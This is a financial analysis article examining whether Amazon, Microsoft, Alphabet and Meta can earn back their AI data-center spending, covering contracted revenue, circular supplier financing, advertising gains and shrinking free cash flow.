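Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, forecasts that AWS revenue will grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which would take it from a run-rate of $184 billion to about $360 billion. Suppose AWS spends $500 billion on capital from 2026 through 2028, somewhat above its current pace. With the same mix of chips and buildings, that capital costs about $107 billion a year. If 60 percent of the extra $177 billion of revenue is left after running costs, AWS has $106 billion to pay for it. Amazon's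 plan would therefore roughly break even at a 10 percent return if the growth arrives on time, but it has little margin for delay.

### Contracts, and who stands behind them

Customers have signed contracts for much of the new capacity. At the end of September, Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted future revenue (up 73 percent in a year, according to its *FY27 Q1*), Amazon had $578 billion and Alphabet had $568 billion. If these contracts, worth $1.8 trillion in all, ran for five years on average, they would bring in about $365 billion a year, only a little more than the $320 billion needed to repay the four companies' AI spending since the start of 2024. However, some of the contracts are for ordinary cloud services, and many are for data centers that don't exist yet and will take more capital to build.

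The value of the contracts depends on whether the customers can pay. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion in contracted revenue. OpenAI's share, about $280 billion, was almost 12 times its yearly revenue at the rate it reported that spring. OpenAI can honor that commitment only if its sales keep growing very fast or investors keep supplying money.

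AI developers have also made much firmer commitments to their suppliers than their customers have made to them. Anthropic has computing contracts that run for years, while its customers have committed to less than one more quarter's worth of purchases. If many of a developer's small customers left, its cloud provider's contracted revenue would look healthy until the developer asked to renegotiate.

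Some suppliers finance the customers who buy from them. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker can report $10 billion of sales, although no money has come from outside the two companies. The investment may still be a good one if the developer later sells enough AI to cover its costs. If not, the chip maker has in effect swapped its products for worthless shares.

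Several of Alphabet's arrangements expose it to its customers in this way. Its contracted revenue includes $16.8 billion, only 3 percent of the total, from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, also reports $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centers and power equipment. If the tenant of such a building fails to pay, Google may have to. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it, and Amazon's profit in the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion gain on its stake.

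Supporters can reply that circular financing matters less once the AI company buying the computing earns its own money. Anthropic's customers, for example, now pay it more than its whole computing bill, which they did not at the end of 2025. That weakens the charge against Anthropic, although some of its customers are startups spending investors' money. OpenAI has not published accounts that would allow the same comparison.

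### Returns through advertising and search

Meta sells little AI directly, and Alphabet uses much of its computing to improve search and advertising. If better models lead people to watch more videos or click on more ads, the extra revenue can pay for chips without any token sales.

Advertising revenue from AI could be substantial. Meta showed 10 percent more advertisements in the third quarter than a year earlier and charged 14 percent more for each, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. Its revenue rose by $13.4 billion, while Google Search revenue rose by $6.8 billion. Together, these increases equal an annual rate of about $80 billion. If AI caused a quarter of this growth, and 80 percent of that revenue was left after running costs, it would pay for about $75 billion of data centers. If AI caused all of the growth, the same margin would pay for $300 billion.

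Nobody outside the companies knows the right share. Both businesses were growing before the AI boom, and an AI answer can also replace search results that would have carried advertisements. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) notes that Alphabet's advertising revenue grew at its slowest rate in five quarters. Meta (2026) reports that its costs rose 68 percent and its operating margin fell from 40 to 20 percent. Without a legal settlement, the margin would still have fallen to about 35 percent.

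AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together took in about $39 billion more in the third quarter than a year before. Much of that increase came from AI developers renting computers to serve their own customers, so adding it to the developers' sales would count the same money twice. Advertising revenue doesn't have this problem, because it comes from buyers who are not included in the $110 billion.

### Can the companies afford to wait?

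Until 2026, the four companies could pay for nearly all their capital spending out of profits, but they no longer can. Their free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash in the third quarter than they brought in.

Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares in that quarter. In June it had announced a larger share sale, which it expected to raise about $85 billion, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway (Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026)). Money raised from shares doesn't have to be repaid, but the new shareholders expect a return. Borrowing at a low rate, such as 5 percent, reduces the revenue a company needs to meet its payments, as the table shows,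 but the chips still have to earn a return, and shareholders take the loss if they earn less than expected.

These companies are in a much stronger position than the heavily indebted telephone companies that laid too much cable in the 1990s. Amazon's operating cash flow was $168 billion over the past year, up 29 percent, and Jassy told investors, "We can fund this plan". If AI revenue disappointed, the companies could also stop ordering chips and have large cash flows again within a year or so.

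It is uncertain how quickly these companies could stop spending, because they have promised to buy so much in advance. Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. It had another $130 billion of leases that had not started. The commitments cover chips, servers and electricity as well as video rights, and run past 2031. If AI revenue stalled in 2027, Alphabet would still have to take delivery of much of this equipment or pay its suppliers to cancel.
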